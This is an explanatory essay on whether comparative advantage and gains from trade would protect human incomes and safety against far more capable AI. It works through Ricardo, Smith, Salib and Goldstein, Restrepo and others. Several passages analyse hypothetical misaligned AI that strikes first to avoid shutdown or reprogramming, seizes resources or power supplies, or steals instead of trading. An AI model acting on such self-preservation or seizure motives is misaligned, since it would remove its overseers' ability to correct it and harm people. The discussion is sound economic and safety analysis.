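# Comparative advantage and gains from trade as protection for humans against far more capable AI

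## What is comparative advantage, and what does it guarantee?

Comparative advantage is an economic principle that explains why two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Economists usually credit it to David Ricardo, an English economist whose main book came out in 1817, and use it mostly to explain trade between countries. They regard it unusually highly. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name one proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. As Jorge Morales Meoqui (2023) retells the story, Samuelson answered some thirty years later that comparative advantage was the only one he could think of.

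The principle has recently come up in arguments about artificial intelligence. Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here means AI that can do every economically useful task people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at practically every task. If an AI that is better than people at everything would still gain from trading with them, people might still earn a living, and a powerful AI might have a reason to leave them unharmed. Both hopes depend on Ricardo's result.

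### Wine and cloth

Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* uses an example with England and Portugal. England needs 100 men for a year to make a certain quantity of cloth and 120 to make a certain quantity of wine. Portugal needs only 90 men for the same cloth and 80 for the same wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can produce each with fewer resources than England can. Portugal can still gain by buying cloth from England.

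The reason is that the two countries give up different amounts of wine to make the same cloth. The opportunity cost of a good is what its producer gives up by not putting the same time or resources to their best alternative use. If we count Ricardo's quantities of cloth and wine as one unit each, the 100 men who make England's cloth could have made 100/120 of a unit of wine, so the opportunity cost of a unit of cloth in England is about 0.83 units of wine. Portugal's 90 cloth workers could have made 90/80, so the opportunity cost there is 1.125 units.

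| | Workers for one cloth | Workers for one wine | What one cloth costs | What one wine costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 100 | 120 | 0.83 wine | 1.2 cloth |
| Portugal | 90 | 80 | 1.125 wine | 0.89 cloth |

England gives up less wine per unit of cloth than Portugal does. This lower opportunity cost gives England the comparative advantage in cloth, even though it is worse at making cloth in absolute terms. Portugal has the comparative advantage in wine. No producer can have a comparative disadvantage in both goods, because the opportunity cost of cloth in wine is the reciprocal of the opportunity cost of wine in cloth.

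Suppose a unit of cloth sells for *p* units of wine. England gains by selling if *p* is above 0.83, the wine it gave up to make the cloth. Portugal gains by buying if *p* is below 1.125, the wine it would have given up to make the cloth itself. Any price between 0.83 and 1.125 leaves both better off.

The extra goods come from specialization. If England has 220 workers and Portugal has 170, each country has just enough to make one unit of each good for itself, and together they produce two units of cloth and two of wine. If England instead makes only cloth and Portugal only wine, the same workers produce 2.2 units of cloth and 2.125 of wine. After the countries trade one unit of cloth for one of wine, England has an extra 0.2 units of cloth, the output of twenty workers, and Portugal has an extra 0.125 units of wine, the output of ten.

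Historians disagree about whether Ricardo meant any of this. Morales Meoqui points out that the four numbers are the men needed to produce the particular lots traded, whereas textbooks long treated them as the labour needed per unit. Morales Meoqui thinks Ricardo wanted only to show that the labour that goes into two goods does not fix the rate at which they exchange between countries. This dispute over Ricardo's intent does not affect the arithmetic.

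A footnote in the same chapter comes closer to the case of a person and an AI. Ricardo describes two men who can both make shoes and hats, one of whom is better at both, by a fifth in hats and by a third in shoes. He asks whether both would benefit if the better man made only shoes and the other only hats. Say the weaker man can make 30 hats or 30 pairs of shoes in a month, and the better man 36 hats or 40 pairs. For each hat he makes, the weaker man gives up one pair of shoes and the better man gives up 1.11 pairs. Both therefore gain if a hat exchanges for between 1 and 1.11 pairs of shoes. That range is narrow because the better man's lead is nearly the same in hats and shoes.

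### A person and an AI

An AI's lead over people could be far more uneven than that. Suppose a person can make 1 unit of food or carry out 1 repair in an hour, while an AI can make 1,000 units of food or carry out 10 repairs with an hour of compute, the computing capacity that AI systems need to run. The person is short of time and the AI is short of compute, a contrast drawn in Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*.

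The AI is a thousand times better than the person at making food and ten times better at repairs. But the person gives up 1 unit of food to do a repair, while the AI gives up 100, because it could have made that much with the tenth of an hour of compute a repair takes. Both benefit if the AI gives the person between 1 and 100 units of food per repair.

At a price of 20 food per repair, the person earns 20 food for an hour of repair work, instead of the 1 food they could grow in that time. The AI spends 72 seconds of compute making the 20 food, instead of six minutes doing the repair. Each repair the person does yields 99 food in gains from trade (the amount by which the parties are better off trading than producing everything for themselves), and the price determines how they share those gains.

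| Price of one repair | The person's gain | The AI's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 food | 1 food | 98 food |
| 20 food | 19 food | 80 food |
| 99 food | 98 food | 1 food |

The window runs from 1 to 100 because the AI's lead in food is a hundred times its lead in repairs. General improvement in AI does not close the window. If the AI became a thousand times faster at both jobs, it would still give up 100 units of food for each repair, so the window would stay where it is.

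Uneven improvement can narrow the window of prices at which both parties gain, or close it. If the AI learned to do 500 repairs an hour while its food output stayed the same, it would give up only 2 food per repair, and the top of the window would drop from 100 to 2. At 1,000 repairs an hour, the two parties' opportunity costs would match, and they would gain nothing from trade. Ricardo observed that trade between England and Portugal might likewise stop if England got better at making wine or Portugal at making cloth.

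### The assumptions

The result depends on conditions that economists normally leave in the background, since between countries they are often close enough to true:

- Each side has a fixed stock of workers, who go on existing whatever they earn.
- Nobody seizes anything.
- Exchange costs nothing.
- Inputs stay with their owners.
- Everyone who can work has work.

*The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007), a modern statement of the theory, gives each country a fixed supply of labour that stays the same size however low wages fall. The model therefore assumes that workers survive on any wage, so nobody can use the theorem to show that the weaker party would survive.

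The assumption of a fixed stock is also odd for AI. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Alignment through Comparative Advantage* objects that an AI does not have a fixed size, unlike a person, or a national economy over the time that trade takes. A person who wanted only to compute prime numbers would have to cooperate with people who grow food, because one person can do only so much work, but an AI with the same goal has no such fixed limit. The objection is stronger over the long run, when owners can add compute, than over periods when compute stays scarce.

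Saylor Academy's textbook list *Ricardian Model Assumptions* does not include seizure. Agents in the model can only produce, buy and sell. The post *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of what changes when agents can also seize resources. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for the hamburger and 20 for the video. If the person trades one video for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10. Both gain from the trade, but the AI would gain far more by taking the 10,000 joules the person spent on the video, which is enough for it to make 500 videos.

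Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models the same problem as a simple game in which an AI can buy or steal zinc that people own. The AI does best if it steals the zinc and gets away with it, because it avoids the price, and worst if it is caught and punished. Trade falls in between, so the AI trades if people can and will punish theft. The theory of trade does not provide that deterrent.

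Free exchange is the least restrictive of the five assumptions for trade between countries. Saylor Academy notes that the key results can still hold with transport costs. In the food and repairs example, trade leaves a gain to share only if the AI spends a total of less than 99 food per repair (just under six minutes of compute) on finding the person, explaining the job and checking the work.

Ricardo was explicit that his argument assumes capital and labour stay in their own countries. If they could move freely, he wrote, it would be better for England's capitalists, and for consumers in both countries, to make both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. He thought people's attachment to home and their fear of losing control of their money abroad prevented this, and he was glad of it. If all 390 workers from the earlier example moved to Portugal and worked at Portuguese rates, they would make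 2.29 units of each good, more than the two countries make by specialising and trading, and no workers would be left in England. For two countries, this would only mean emigration, but it is more serious for people and AI, because land and energy that support a person could in principle support machines.

Full employment is the assumption people most often overlook. The model assumes that all available labour is used, so it is circular to conclude from it that everyone will have a job. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, a LessWrong post, makes the related point that no economic law ensures there will be as many jobs as people who want them.

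### What follows, and what does not

If all five assumptions hold, there are prices at which trade leaves at least one party better off and neither worse off than under autarky, where each lives only on what it produces itself. This guarantees nothing about how much either party ends up with beyond that comparison.

Comparative advantage also does not fix the terms of trade, which are the rate at which one party's product exchanges for the other's. The philosopher and economist John Stuart Mill explained in *The Principles of Political Economy* that the two countries' cost ratios set the limits of this rate, and demand on each side determines where it falls between them. In Mill's example, ten yards of cloth took as much labour to make as 15 yards of linen in England and 20 in Germany. At a rate of 18, England gains three yards on every 15 and Germany saves two on every 20. But Mill also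 described a case in which Germans want a fixed amount of cloth, however cheap it gets. English buyers then bid up the price of linen until Germany has almost the whole benefit and England is barely better off than without trade.

Gains from trade also don't guarantee that either side can live on its share. Suppose a person works ten hours a day and needs 15 units of food a day to stay alive. Alone, the person produces 10. By selling repairs at 1.1 units of food each, the person earns 11. This is a gain, as the theorem requires, but it is still too little to survive on.

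If people keep the land and other resources they used to feed themselves before there was any AI, they can survive under autarky, and trade can only improve on that. The person's 1 food an hour depends on having a field, water and seed. Someone who has sold the field, can no longer afford the rent, or has had it taken away may produce nothing alone. Trade will still leave that person no worse off than autarky, but autarky may no longer keep them alive.

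### The income claim and the safety claim

Two different conclusions about AI get drawn from all this, and they need different things to be true.

The income claim is that people will still earn a living. For that, pay must stay above the subsistence wage, the lowest pay that buys the food, shelter and energy a person needs to live. Critics sometimes overstate what the claim's better-known defenders argue. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith says he argued only that well-paid work for everyone is possible, however good AI gets. *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that comparative advantage guarantees work but not enough to eat. The post is optimistic for other reasons, including technology that makes workers more productive and rising incomes that people will spend on things other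 people make. These are forecasts about the economy that could turn out right, but they don't follow from Ricardo's theorem.

The safety claim is that an AI will have a reason not to harm or displace people, because it would lose a trading partner. The fullest version is in Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They argue that under present law, a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its makers or people in general do not want, can expect its owners to shut it down or reprogram it, so each side does best by striking first. Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. People and AIs could then make many small, enforceable bargains, such as trading compute for a vaccine. Over time, these would be worth more to each side than seizing what it could by force.

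The safety claim depends on whether the AI does better by trading with people than by taking their resources. The theorem does not address this, because it only compares trading with people to ignoring them.

The two claims can also conflict. Each repair yields a gain of 99 food for the person and the AI to split. At a price of 99, the person lives well, but the AI gains only 1 food and would lose almost nothing if the person disappeared. At a price of 2, the AI has much more to lose, but the person earns little. Deardorff describes the extreme case. When one country is too small to meet the demand for the good it specialises in, its larger partner keeps making both goods, trades at its own cost ratio, and "neither gains nor loses from trade". An AI economy that needed far more repairs than humans could do would be such a partner. A repair would fetch the full 100 food, an excellent wage,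 but the AIs would be no worse off if every human repairer were gone.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their scheme does not work in all conditions. An AI might trade with people for the land, metal or compute they own, but only until it has acquired those things. After that, the arrangement depends on human labour being worth something to AIs. If it is not, they concede, an AI's best strategy is once again to seize what people have.

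## Why would an AI that is better at everything still hire people?

Noah Smith made the best-known case for the income claim on Noahpinion in March 2024, and reposted it in 2026 with some clarifications. He grants that AI may one day beat people at every conceivable task. Even then, he thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that the vast majority of people would have well-paid jobs, many of them much like the jobs of 2024.

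Smith's first example is a venture capitalist called Marc, who is better than his secretary at both making deals and typing. He hires the secretary anyway, because an hour spent typing is an hour not spent on deals, which are worth far more. (Smith took the example from Greg Mankiw's economics textbook, and Mankiw took it from Samuelson.) The secretary has a job because there is only one Marc. If Marc could copy himself for less than the secretary's salary, he would make copies until he ran out of good deals, then make another to do the typing.

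So the argument needs a limit that applies to the AI but not to people, which Smith calls a producer-specific constraint. Smith chooses compute. The world has only so much of it at any given moment, however fast companies build chips, and human brains and muscles use none of it. Energy doesn't qualify, because people need it too.

### What a gigaflop is worth

In Smith's main example, one gigaflop of compute can run an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's one-hour appointment is worth $200. (A gigaflop is strictly a measure of computing speed, but Smith treats it as a quantity of compute.) The same gigaflop could instead run an AI electrical engineer that produces $2,000 of value. An owner who used it for medicine would give up $2,000 to gain $1,000, so the owner uses it for engineering and the human doctor sees the patient.

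Suppose the doctor's next-best job would produce $50 an hour. With the AI in engineering and the doctor in medicine, they produce $2,200 an hour. If the AI took the appointment and the doctor took the other job, they would produce $1,050.

Smith thinks the doctor's pay could be very good, because AI would make her customers rich. If income per head reached $10 million, he writes, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut or $2,000 for an appointment. But he expects a difficult transition. AI might take over the job of doctor, and the job might return to people a decade later because compute had more valuable uses, but by then the medical schools would have declined.

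### An AI with goals of its own

Smith assumes that people own the AI and collect its profits, though he worries that this arrangement could end. Salib and Goldstein consider the case he leaves aside, in which AIs have goals of their own. Their plan for AI rights depends in the long run on people's work staying valuable to those AIs.

Salib and Goldstein suspect that people will stay better than AI at some jobs for longer than expected, because training data for certain tasks may be hard to get and robots may handle delicate things worse than human hands do. But they think AI will probably overtake people at every task that AIs value economically. After that, comparative advantage is the only reason for an AI to hire anyone.

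Salib and Goldstein illustrate comparative advantage with an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. This AI is better than people at every job involved in building and maintaining itself, and much better than people at finding primes. Any resources it uses to steer robots around its server racks are unavailable for finding primes. It therefore does better to have people look after the servers in exchange for something it can provide while giving up few primes, such as a vaccine formula.

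Someone like Marc has limited hours, but an AI can copy itself and do both jobs at once, so the comparison with a busy human fails on this point. The AI can still run short of the chips or electricity needed to run its copies.

The outcome for people depends on whether the AI is short of electricity or chips. People need energy to stay alive, and the AI by assumption gets more work out of each watt-hour than they do. An AI short of electricity would therefore do best to maintain its own servers, seize the world's power supply and let people starve. But people don't need AI chips to stay alive, so an AI that is short of chips and has plenty of energy can hire people and pay them partly in energy.

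From this Salib and Goldstein draw two conditions for lasting trade:

1. The resource that limits the AI must be one that human labour hardly competes for.
2. The AI must give up something valuable whenever it diverts one more unit of that resource.

The second condition holds because there are infinitely many primes. An AI that wanted only the first billion would eventually finish, and its idle chips could then run the maintenance robots without setting back its goal. The first condition is plausible on any given day but less so over years, because an AI that is short of chips has a strong reason to make more, and chip factories take land, energy and metal.

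If both conditions hold, Salib and Goldstein think people could become immensely wealthy, though most might never work for an AI. AIs would have such valuable things to do that ordinary people couldn't afford to hire them, so people would keep hiring one another, and AI's inventions would make them more productive. Human work might even take a growing share of spending as machine-made goods get cheaper, just as farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy in the twentieth century because their products got cheaper. But Salib and Goldstein admit that the size of human work's share depends on how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheap.

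### Does abundance get rid of opportunity cost?

Johannes Hoefler, one of Smith's readers, asked whether the argument would still hold if AI became exponentially cheaper, as microchips and solar panels have. Smith replied on Noahpinion that it would, however much physical abundance there was. He argued that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI. That demand raises the value of AI's best uses, which makes it wasteful to put AI into its worst uses. He concluded that AI's opportunity cost rises "without limit" as AI produces more.

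Smith is right that compute will always have an opportunity cost as long as its owners have to choose between uses. But that isn't enough to protect people. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* observed that AI could make human labour essentially worthless without being costless, as long as it is highly scalable and cheaper than the minimum cost of keeping a person alive.

Smith's reply also starts from AI's most productive uses, but the price of compute depends on the least productive use that still gets any. The $2,000 engineering job protects the doctor only while more engineering of that kind remains to be done. Once there are enough gigaflops to do all of it, the next gigaflop goes to the next-best job, and the price drops to what that job is worth.

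An AI appointment is worth five human ones, so a fifth of a gigaflop can do an hour of the doctor's work, if patients care only about the value they get. The cost of replacing her falls along with the value of the best job still waiting for compute:

| Best job still waiting, per gigaflop | Cost of replacing the doctor for an hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 |
| $1,000 | $200 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $1 | $0.20 |

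If a gigaflop of compute is worth $2,000 in its best other use, nobody would spend $400 of compute to replace a doctor's $200 appointment. If the gigaflop is worth $50, she can't charge more than $10 an hour, and if it is worth $1, she can't charge more than 20 cents. Patients would hire her in every case if she charged little enough, because the opportunity cost of the gigaflop is always above zero.

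The copying objection concerns how far down this table an economy would go. Companies profit from adding compute as long as another gigaflop earns more than it costs to make and run, so they will keep copying the AI until its least valuable use is worth no more than the cost of one more copy. Restrepo (2025), who models growth after AGI, finds that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute needed to reproduce human work. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* (2026) goes further, writing that copying drives opportunity cost to zero because an owner who can double the number of AIs doesn't have to choose between two jobs. That goes too far, since the second set of AIs still needs chips and power, but even a low opportunity cost would hurt the doctor.

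Cheap AI would also make goods cheaper, so a wage of $10 might buy more than it does today. Another commenter on the same post thinks the outcome depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. That seems right, and if compute gets very cheap, the best hope for people is that prices fall faster. But the cost of making AI may have further to fall than the cost of feeding and housing a person.

### Three beliefs that don't fit together

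Steven Byrnes suggests in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that people in this debate often talk past each other because economists hold two well-tested beliefs that give opposite answers about what an AGI worker would cost, including its chips, electricity and remote-controlled robots.

The first belief is that the amount of work to be done is not fixed. When the population grows, wages may dip for a while, but people find new productive things to do and labour keeps its value. AGIs that can found companies and learn trades would also keep finding things to do, so the price of running one would stay high. People would then still have well-paid work alongside them, much as less skilled workers find jobs today. Smith's reply to Hoefler relies on this belief.

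The second belief is that manufacturers respond to higher demand by making more, which brings the price back down. If demand for socks quadrupled overnight, socks would cost more until new factories brought the price back to about where it was, and experience and scale might lower it further. AGI is a manufactured product, so its price should come down too, and people who compete with it could end up unable to earn enough to eat. Byrnes guesses, from how much calculation a human brain does, that running an AGI would probably cost well under ten cents an hour at today's prices.

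The two beliefs can both be true if the economy grows extraordinarily fast. Suppose a package of chips and robots costs $10,000 to build and earns $50,000 a year. Its owner could build five more with the first year's earnings, and all six would earn enough the next year to build another thirty. If new work appeared fast enough to keep the earnings up, the economy would multiply every year. Byrnes thinks sustained growth far above 100% a year is the correct conclusion from the premises. That contradicts a third belief, that growth will stay near its historical rates, so nobody can consistently hold all three.

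In the post, Byrnes says that anyone with a forecast has to argue for either new factories or new uses for AGI coming faster, but he doesn't choose between them. In the comments he sides with those who expect human pay to collapse, though his main expectation is that AGI will take over, which would make the question moot. One commenter imagines an economy with a hundred times as many AIs as people, where unemployment could be 1% with every human out of work. If the first belief is right, somebody will find something useful to do, but in that economy it could always be an AI.

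### Could AI run out of things to do?

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano 2025) uses a small formal model to examine the demand side of this race. The economy has a stock of problems, each worth 1 when solved. A person or an AI solves some fraction of the problems they try, depending on how much they know. If there are more problems than compute to work on them, compute has a price and people earn money by saving compute. Garicano compares this to getting paid for fuel efficiency.

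If there is more compute than problems, and the AI can work without a human, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, and the income goes mainly to whoever owns the problems.

Garicano then lets entrepreneurs create new problems at a fixed cost. Creating a problem means turning a messy need into a job that AI can do, which includes specifying it, supplying the data and checking the result. If the cost is below the value the AI adds, entrepreneurs keep creating problems until compute is scarce again, and compute then rents for the difference. If the AI solves 90% of problems and each problem costs 0.3 to prepare, a unit of compute rents for 0.6, and people can earn money by saving compute.

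This answers the worry that AI will run out of useful work, and it makes Smith's claim about endless demand more precise. But the price of compute can be positive and still tiny. If a problem cost 0.89 to prepare, compute would rent for 0.01, and people would be paid proportionally less for saving it. Garicano also takes the amount of compute in each period as given, so his model leaves out the other half of Byrnes's race, in which chip makers keep building until compute earns no more than it costs to produce.

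### Newman's exchange with Smith

In an email exchange published as *Conversation with Noah Smith*, the blogger Steve Newman asked Smith to imagine a planetary overlord who cares only about increasing material wealth. Newman couldn't see why this overlord would spend anything on feeding and housing inefficient workers when the same resources could go into "fabs fabs fabs", meaning chip factories. A farm robot could instead clear land for a factory, farmland could hold solar panels, and the electricity that lights homes could power the construction.

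Newman accepted that compute is always limited in the short term, because nobody can turn energy into compute overnight. But he objected that Smith compares hiring a person only with the other things an existing chip could do. Over several years, one could instead spend what the person would have consumed on building another chip, which Newman thought would pay for itself fairly quickly.

Smith's original post gave a reason to doubt this. According to Rock's Law, a rule of thumb in the semiconductor industry, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have not changed much, so Smith inferred that something other than energy makes compute expensive, and that these other bottlenecks might keep it scarce. Newman replied that the world could still build new factories at the higher price, and could keep building the previous generation if the newest became unaffordable.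 Smith agreed. When Newman asked whether the overriding long-run aim would be to get better at turning energy into compute, Smith answered, "I don't know; that depends on technological considerations."

He compared Newman's overlord to a standard classroom case in which one person is born owning everything and everyone else starves. He argued that governments could prevent such an outcome just by limiting how much energy goes to data centres, without a mass of new rules.

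Smith and Newman ended up agreeing on most points. If nature or the law limits how many resources can go into AI, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work for people. Governments could also share out the wealth, in which case people wouldn't need the work. Without such limits or redistribution, a large part of the population might fall into poverty, though Smith added that this assumes AI has replaced human skills across the board. Newman said he didn't expect any serious natural limit.

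Smith's reply meets the objection if a government is willing to act. A legal cap on data centres would keep compute scarce, and so keep the doctor near the top of the table above. But the reply doesn't show that a market left to itself would keep her there, and Smith has since put more weight on the law. In the introduction to the 2026 repost on Noahpinion, he gives compute constraints and restrictions on the land and energy that data centres use as examples of limits specific to AI. He says that both amount to restricting data centres, and that readers can take the post as a case for doing so.

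A legal cap on compute does less to support the safety claim, because the scarcer it made compute, the more a misaligned AI would gain by getting round it. Salib and Goldstein do want a related limit, which is to deny AIs any right to reproduce. They argue that an AI is as easy to copy as a file, that its copies could soon outnumber people by orders of magnitude, and that so many copies could coordinate with one another and stop caring about trade with people. Salib has argued elsewhere that AIs may have their own reasons not to make copies. If so, that would slow the process the objection describes, although a company that owned the AI could still copy it.

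### The argument in 2026

Writers have continued to make the argument this year, often in Ricardo's simple form. In May, Econlib published a version in which a master weaver is better at every task but still leaves the bobbin winding to an apprentice. David Deming, an economist and the dean of Harvard College, devoted a podcast episode in the summer to why even superintelligence wouldn't end human work. He names Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluator METR, as his friendly adversary on whether comparative advantage survives "free, infinitely replicable AI". If the copying objection is right, people could be harmed even if AI isn't free.

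Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built a tool that shows how human workers keep a comparative advantage even when AIs are much better at everything. Charles Dillon, in *On Comparative Advantage and AGI*, agrees that the tool demonstrates this, but points out that it doesn't guarantee pay above any particular level. Krier himself forecasts only that people working with AI will outdo AI alone for a long time, roughly ten to twenty years. He lists highly abundant compute, a danger the critics also cite, among the things that would end this period.

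The essayist David Oks used the comparative advantage argument in February to tell ordinary people not to worry about losing their jobs. In a passage quoted in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, he writes that even if AI had an absolute advantage in every task, it could still make sense to combine it with people. His test is whether adding a person to the process increases its output.

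This is a different argument from Smith's, though both of them call it comparative advantage. Smith's doctor has work because the AI is busy elsewhere, while Oks's workers have jobs because they add something to what the AI does, which could be true with any amount of compute. Radiology is a good example of Oks's argument. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and within a year an AI system beat them on some benchmarks. Garicano reports that demand for radiologists and their wages are still at all-time highs, because in practice AI needs a person to handle unusual cases and take legal responsibility. The example doesn't show whether radiologists would do as well beside an AI that could handle all of that alone.

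A worker can also pass Oks's test and earn too little to live on. In *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, published the next day, a researcher who studies how AI might gradually disempower people argued that Oks could be right about comparative advantage even if wages collapsed and the owners of AI took most of the gains. The reply cites Erik Brynjolfsson's study of millions of payroll records, which found a 13% relative fall in employment since late 2022 among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The researcher concedes that the evidence so far is inconclusive. It also comes from AI that was still worse than people at much of their work, so it tests Oks's argument, in which people complement the AI, better than it tests Smith's.

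## What would human work be paid once machines could do all of it?

In the food and repairs example, a repair sells for the full 100 units of food if the AI economy needs far more repairs than people can do, as in the extreme case that Deardorff describes. Competition among AIs keeps the price at that level.

If repairs sold for 90 food instead, AIs would do better to buy repairs than to do them, because an AI gives up 100 food for each repair it does. People could supply only a small fraction of the repairs AIs would then want, so competing buyers would bid the price up. At 110 food, AIs would earn more by selling repairs than by growing food, and the extra repairs would push the price back down. If AIs are doing both jobs, an hour of compute must earn the same in each, and that happens only at 100 food per repair.

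So the person earns 100 food an hour, and people get the entire gain from trade because there are so few of them.

But the AI economy's costs now fix people's pay, and those costs can change. Suppose AI gets better at repairs while its food output stays at 1,000 units per hour of compute:

| Repairs AI can do in an hour of compute | Food paid for one repair | Hourly pay of a person with a field | Hourly pay of a person without one |
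|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 food | 100 food |
| 100 | 10 | 10 food | 10 food |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 food | 1 food |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 food | 0.1 food |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 1 food | 0.01 food |

At 1,000 repairs an hour, where the two sides' opportunity costs match, pay is down to the autarky level of 1 food an hour.

Someone who still has a field can always stop doing repairs and grow food, so their income can't fall below what they can grow. Once AI does 10,000 repairs an hour, they start to gain from trade again, since an hour of farming then buys ten repairs. A person who owns no land has only repairs to sell, and their pay keeps falling with the price of a repair. The field protects its owner only while they keep it, and only if it grows enough to live on.

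AI progress in the other job, producing food, raises the person's pay. If AI's food output doubled to 2,000 and its repair output stayed at 10, a repair would trade for 200 units of food and the person's pay would double. People therefore gain when AI improves faster at producing what they buy than at producing what they sell.

### When a trading partner gets better at your job

Economists know this problem from arguments about globalization. In *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists*, Samuelson (2004) disagreed with colleagues who claimed that a country's gains from free trade always outweigh its losses. In his example, the United States has 100 workers and China has 1,000. An American worker can make 2 units of good 1 or 0.5 units of good 2, while a Chinese worker can make 0.05 units of good 1 or 0.2 units of good 2. Everyone spends half their income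 on each good, and Samuelson measures income as the square root of the product of the two quantities.

| | US income per head | Chinese income per head |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Free trade | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Free trade, China 4 times better at good 2 (its export) | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Free trade, China 16 times better at good 1 (the US export) | 0.5 | 0.2 |

China ends up equally well off after either improvement, but one doubles American income and the other halves it. In the last row, both countries must give up 4 units of good 1 to make a unit of good 2, so neither has a reason to trade. American workers are as productive as before, but they can no longer get more of good 2 by trading for it than by making it themselves.

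This can happen even if trade continues. In an appendix, Samuelson adds a third good that both countries make. When China's productivity in making that good doubles, the United States switches to importing all of it and loses about a fifth of its real income.

World income still rises in all these cases, so the winners could compensate the losers. In the paper's abstract, Samuelson calls this "some cold comfort" when the winners and losers live in different countries. He didn't think this justified tariffs, which he expected would often do more harm than good.

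The American loss stops at 0.5 because the Americans keep their land, their workers and their technology. Samuelson's model has no way for China to acquire any of these, so the same autarky floor protects the Americans and the person with a field.

### Restrepo's model

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo extends this reasoning from two goods to all the work in an economy. He defines AGI as the know-how that lets AI systems replace a unit of any kind of human work with a finite amount of compute, though the amount needed might still be too large to be worth using. This includes physical work, where AI controls machines, and work that depends on human warmth, since he thinks enough compute could make up for the missing human touch. He asks, for example, whether you would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman team were available at any hour. He also assumes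 that the stock of compute is finite at any moment but grows without limit.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is essential to growth. If the economy keeps growing, either the amount of this work keeps growing or its price rises without limit. Possible examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed, at a bounded price, while everything else expands. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

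Restrepo shows that AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. This seems to contradict Ricardo's theory, in which AI would specialize in some jobs and people in others. In his conference slides, Restrepo supposes that AI makes only bread and people make only wine. The supply of bread grows with compute while the supply of wine stays the same. He asks, "What good is a world with abundance of bread and no wine?" If wine is a bottleneck, either output stalls or wine becomes so expensive that it is worth using AI to make it.

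Ricardo's theory requires only that at least one side specialize, as Restrepo points out in a footnote. A large enough AI economy makes everything, including both food and repairs.

Once AI can do all work, a person's contribution is the compute they save. Suppose AI needs 2 units of compute to match a person's hour of baking and 5 to match an hour of winemaking, and people want bread and wine in equal amounts. AI then needs 7 units of compute to make an hour's worth of each. If there are 1,000 units of compute an hour and ten people, all ten should make wine, since that saves the most compute. Their work saves 50 units an hour, so the economy produces as much as it would with 1,050 units and no people, which is 150 hours' worth of each good.

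If one person leaves, output falls by 5/7 of a unit, and in a competitive market that marginal product is the person's hourly wage. If compute doubles to 2,000, output nearly doubles, to about 293, but each person still saves 5 units of compute and still earns 5/7. The same is true with any number of goods, as long as AI makes all of them. Output is proportional to total compute plus the compute that people save:

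*Y = A × (Q + compute saved by people)*

Here *Q* is the stock of compute and *A* is the output per unit of compute. A worker earns *A* times the compute they save in their best job. Wages stay positive, but they stop growing with the economy.

This limit also applies to supplementary work. People may keep doing some of it indefinitely, but Restrepo shows that it pays less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them. If it paid more, owners of compute would automate it. These jobs remain because so many people do them that the pay is too low to make automation worthwhile.

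Labour's share of income then tends to zero as compute grows. In the bread and wine example, ten people earn 4.8% of output when there are 1,000 units of compute and 2.4% when there are 2,000. Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain does between 10^15 and 10^18 operations a second, and that the world's computers might eventually do 10^54. Even on the highest brain estimate, eight billion people would then account for about one part in 10^26 of the total. The economy is far from that limit. Restrepo puts the current capacity of the world's computers at 10^21 operations a second, which matches between a thousand and a million brains.

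### Before machines can do everything

The long-run result of this model is little guide to how wages would change before then, and they could rise a long way before they fall. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study this with a model in which tasks differ in complexity and machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. People can do all tasks. The tasks are complements, meaning that a lot of one doesn't make up for a shortage of another.

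The easiest way to see their result is to put numbers into their production function. Count as one machine whatever can do the work of one person on any task it is able to do, and set the wage of a person in an economy without machines to 1. (The figures assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, a measure of how easily one task replaces another.)

| Share of tasks machines can do | Wage with 9 machines per person | Wage with 99 machines per person |
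|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| 70% | 4.3 | 10.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 18.5 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 30.3 |
| 95% | 1.0 | 18.5 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Automation raises wages at first, because machines take over part of the work and people become the scarce input in the rest. But with 9 machines per person, wages are back to where they started by the time machines can do 90% of tasks. At 95%, the tasks that only people can do need half of the workers. The other half have to do tasks that machines do equally well, so they earn what a machine earns. Workers can move between the two groups, so everyone's pay drops to that level.

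This is Korinek and Suh's threshold: labour can lose its scarcity value while there are still tasks that only people can do.

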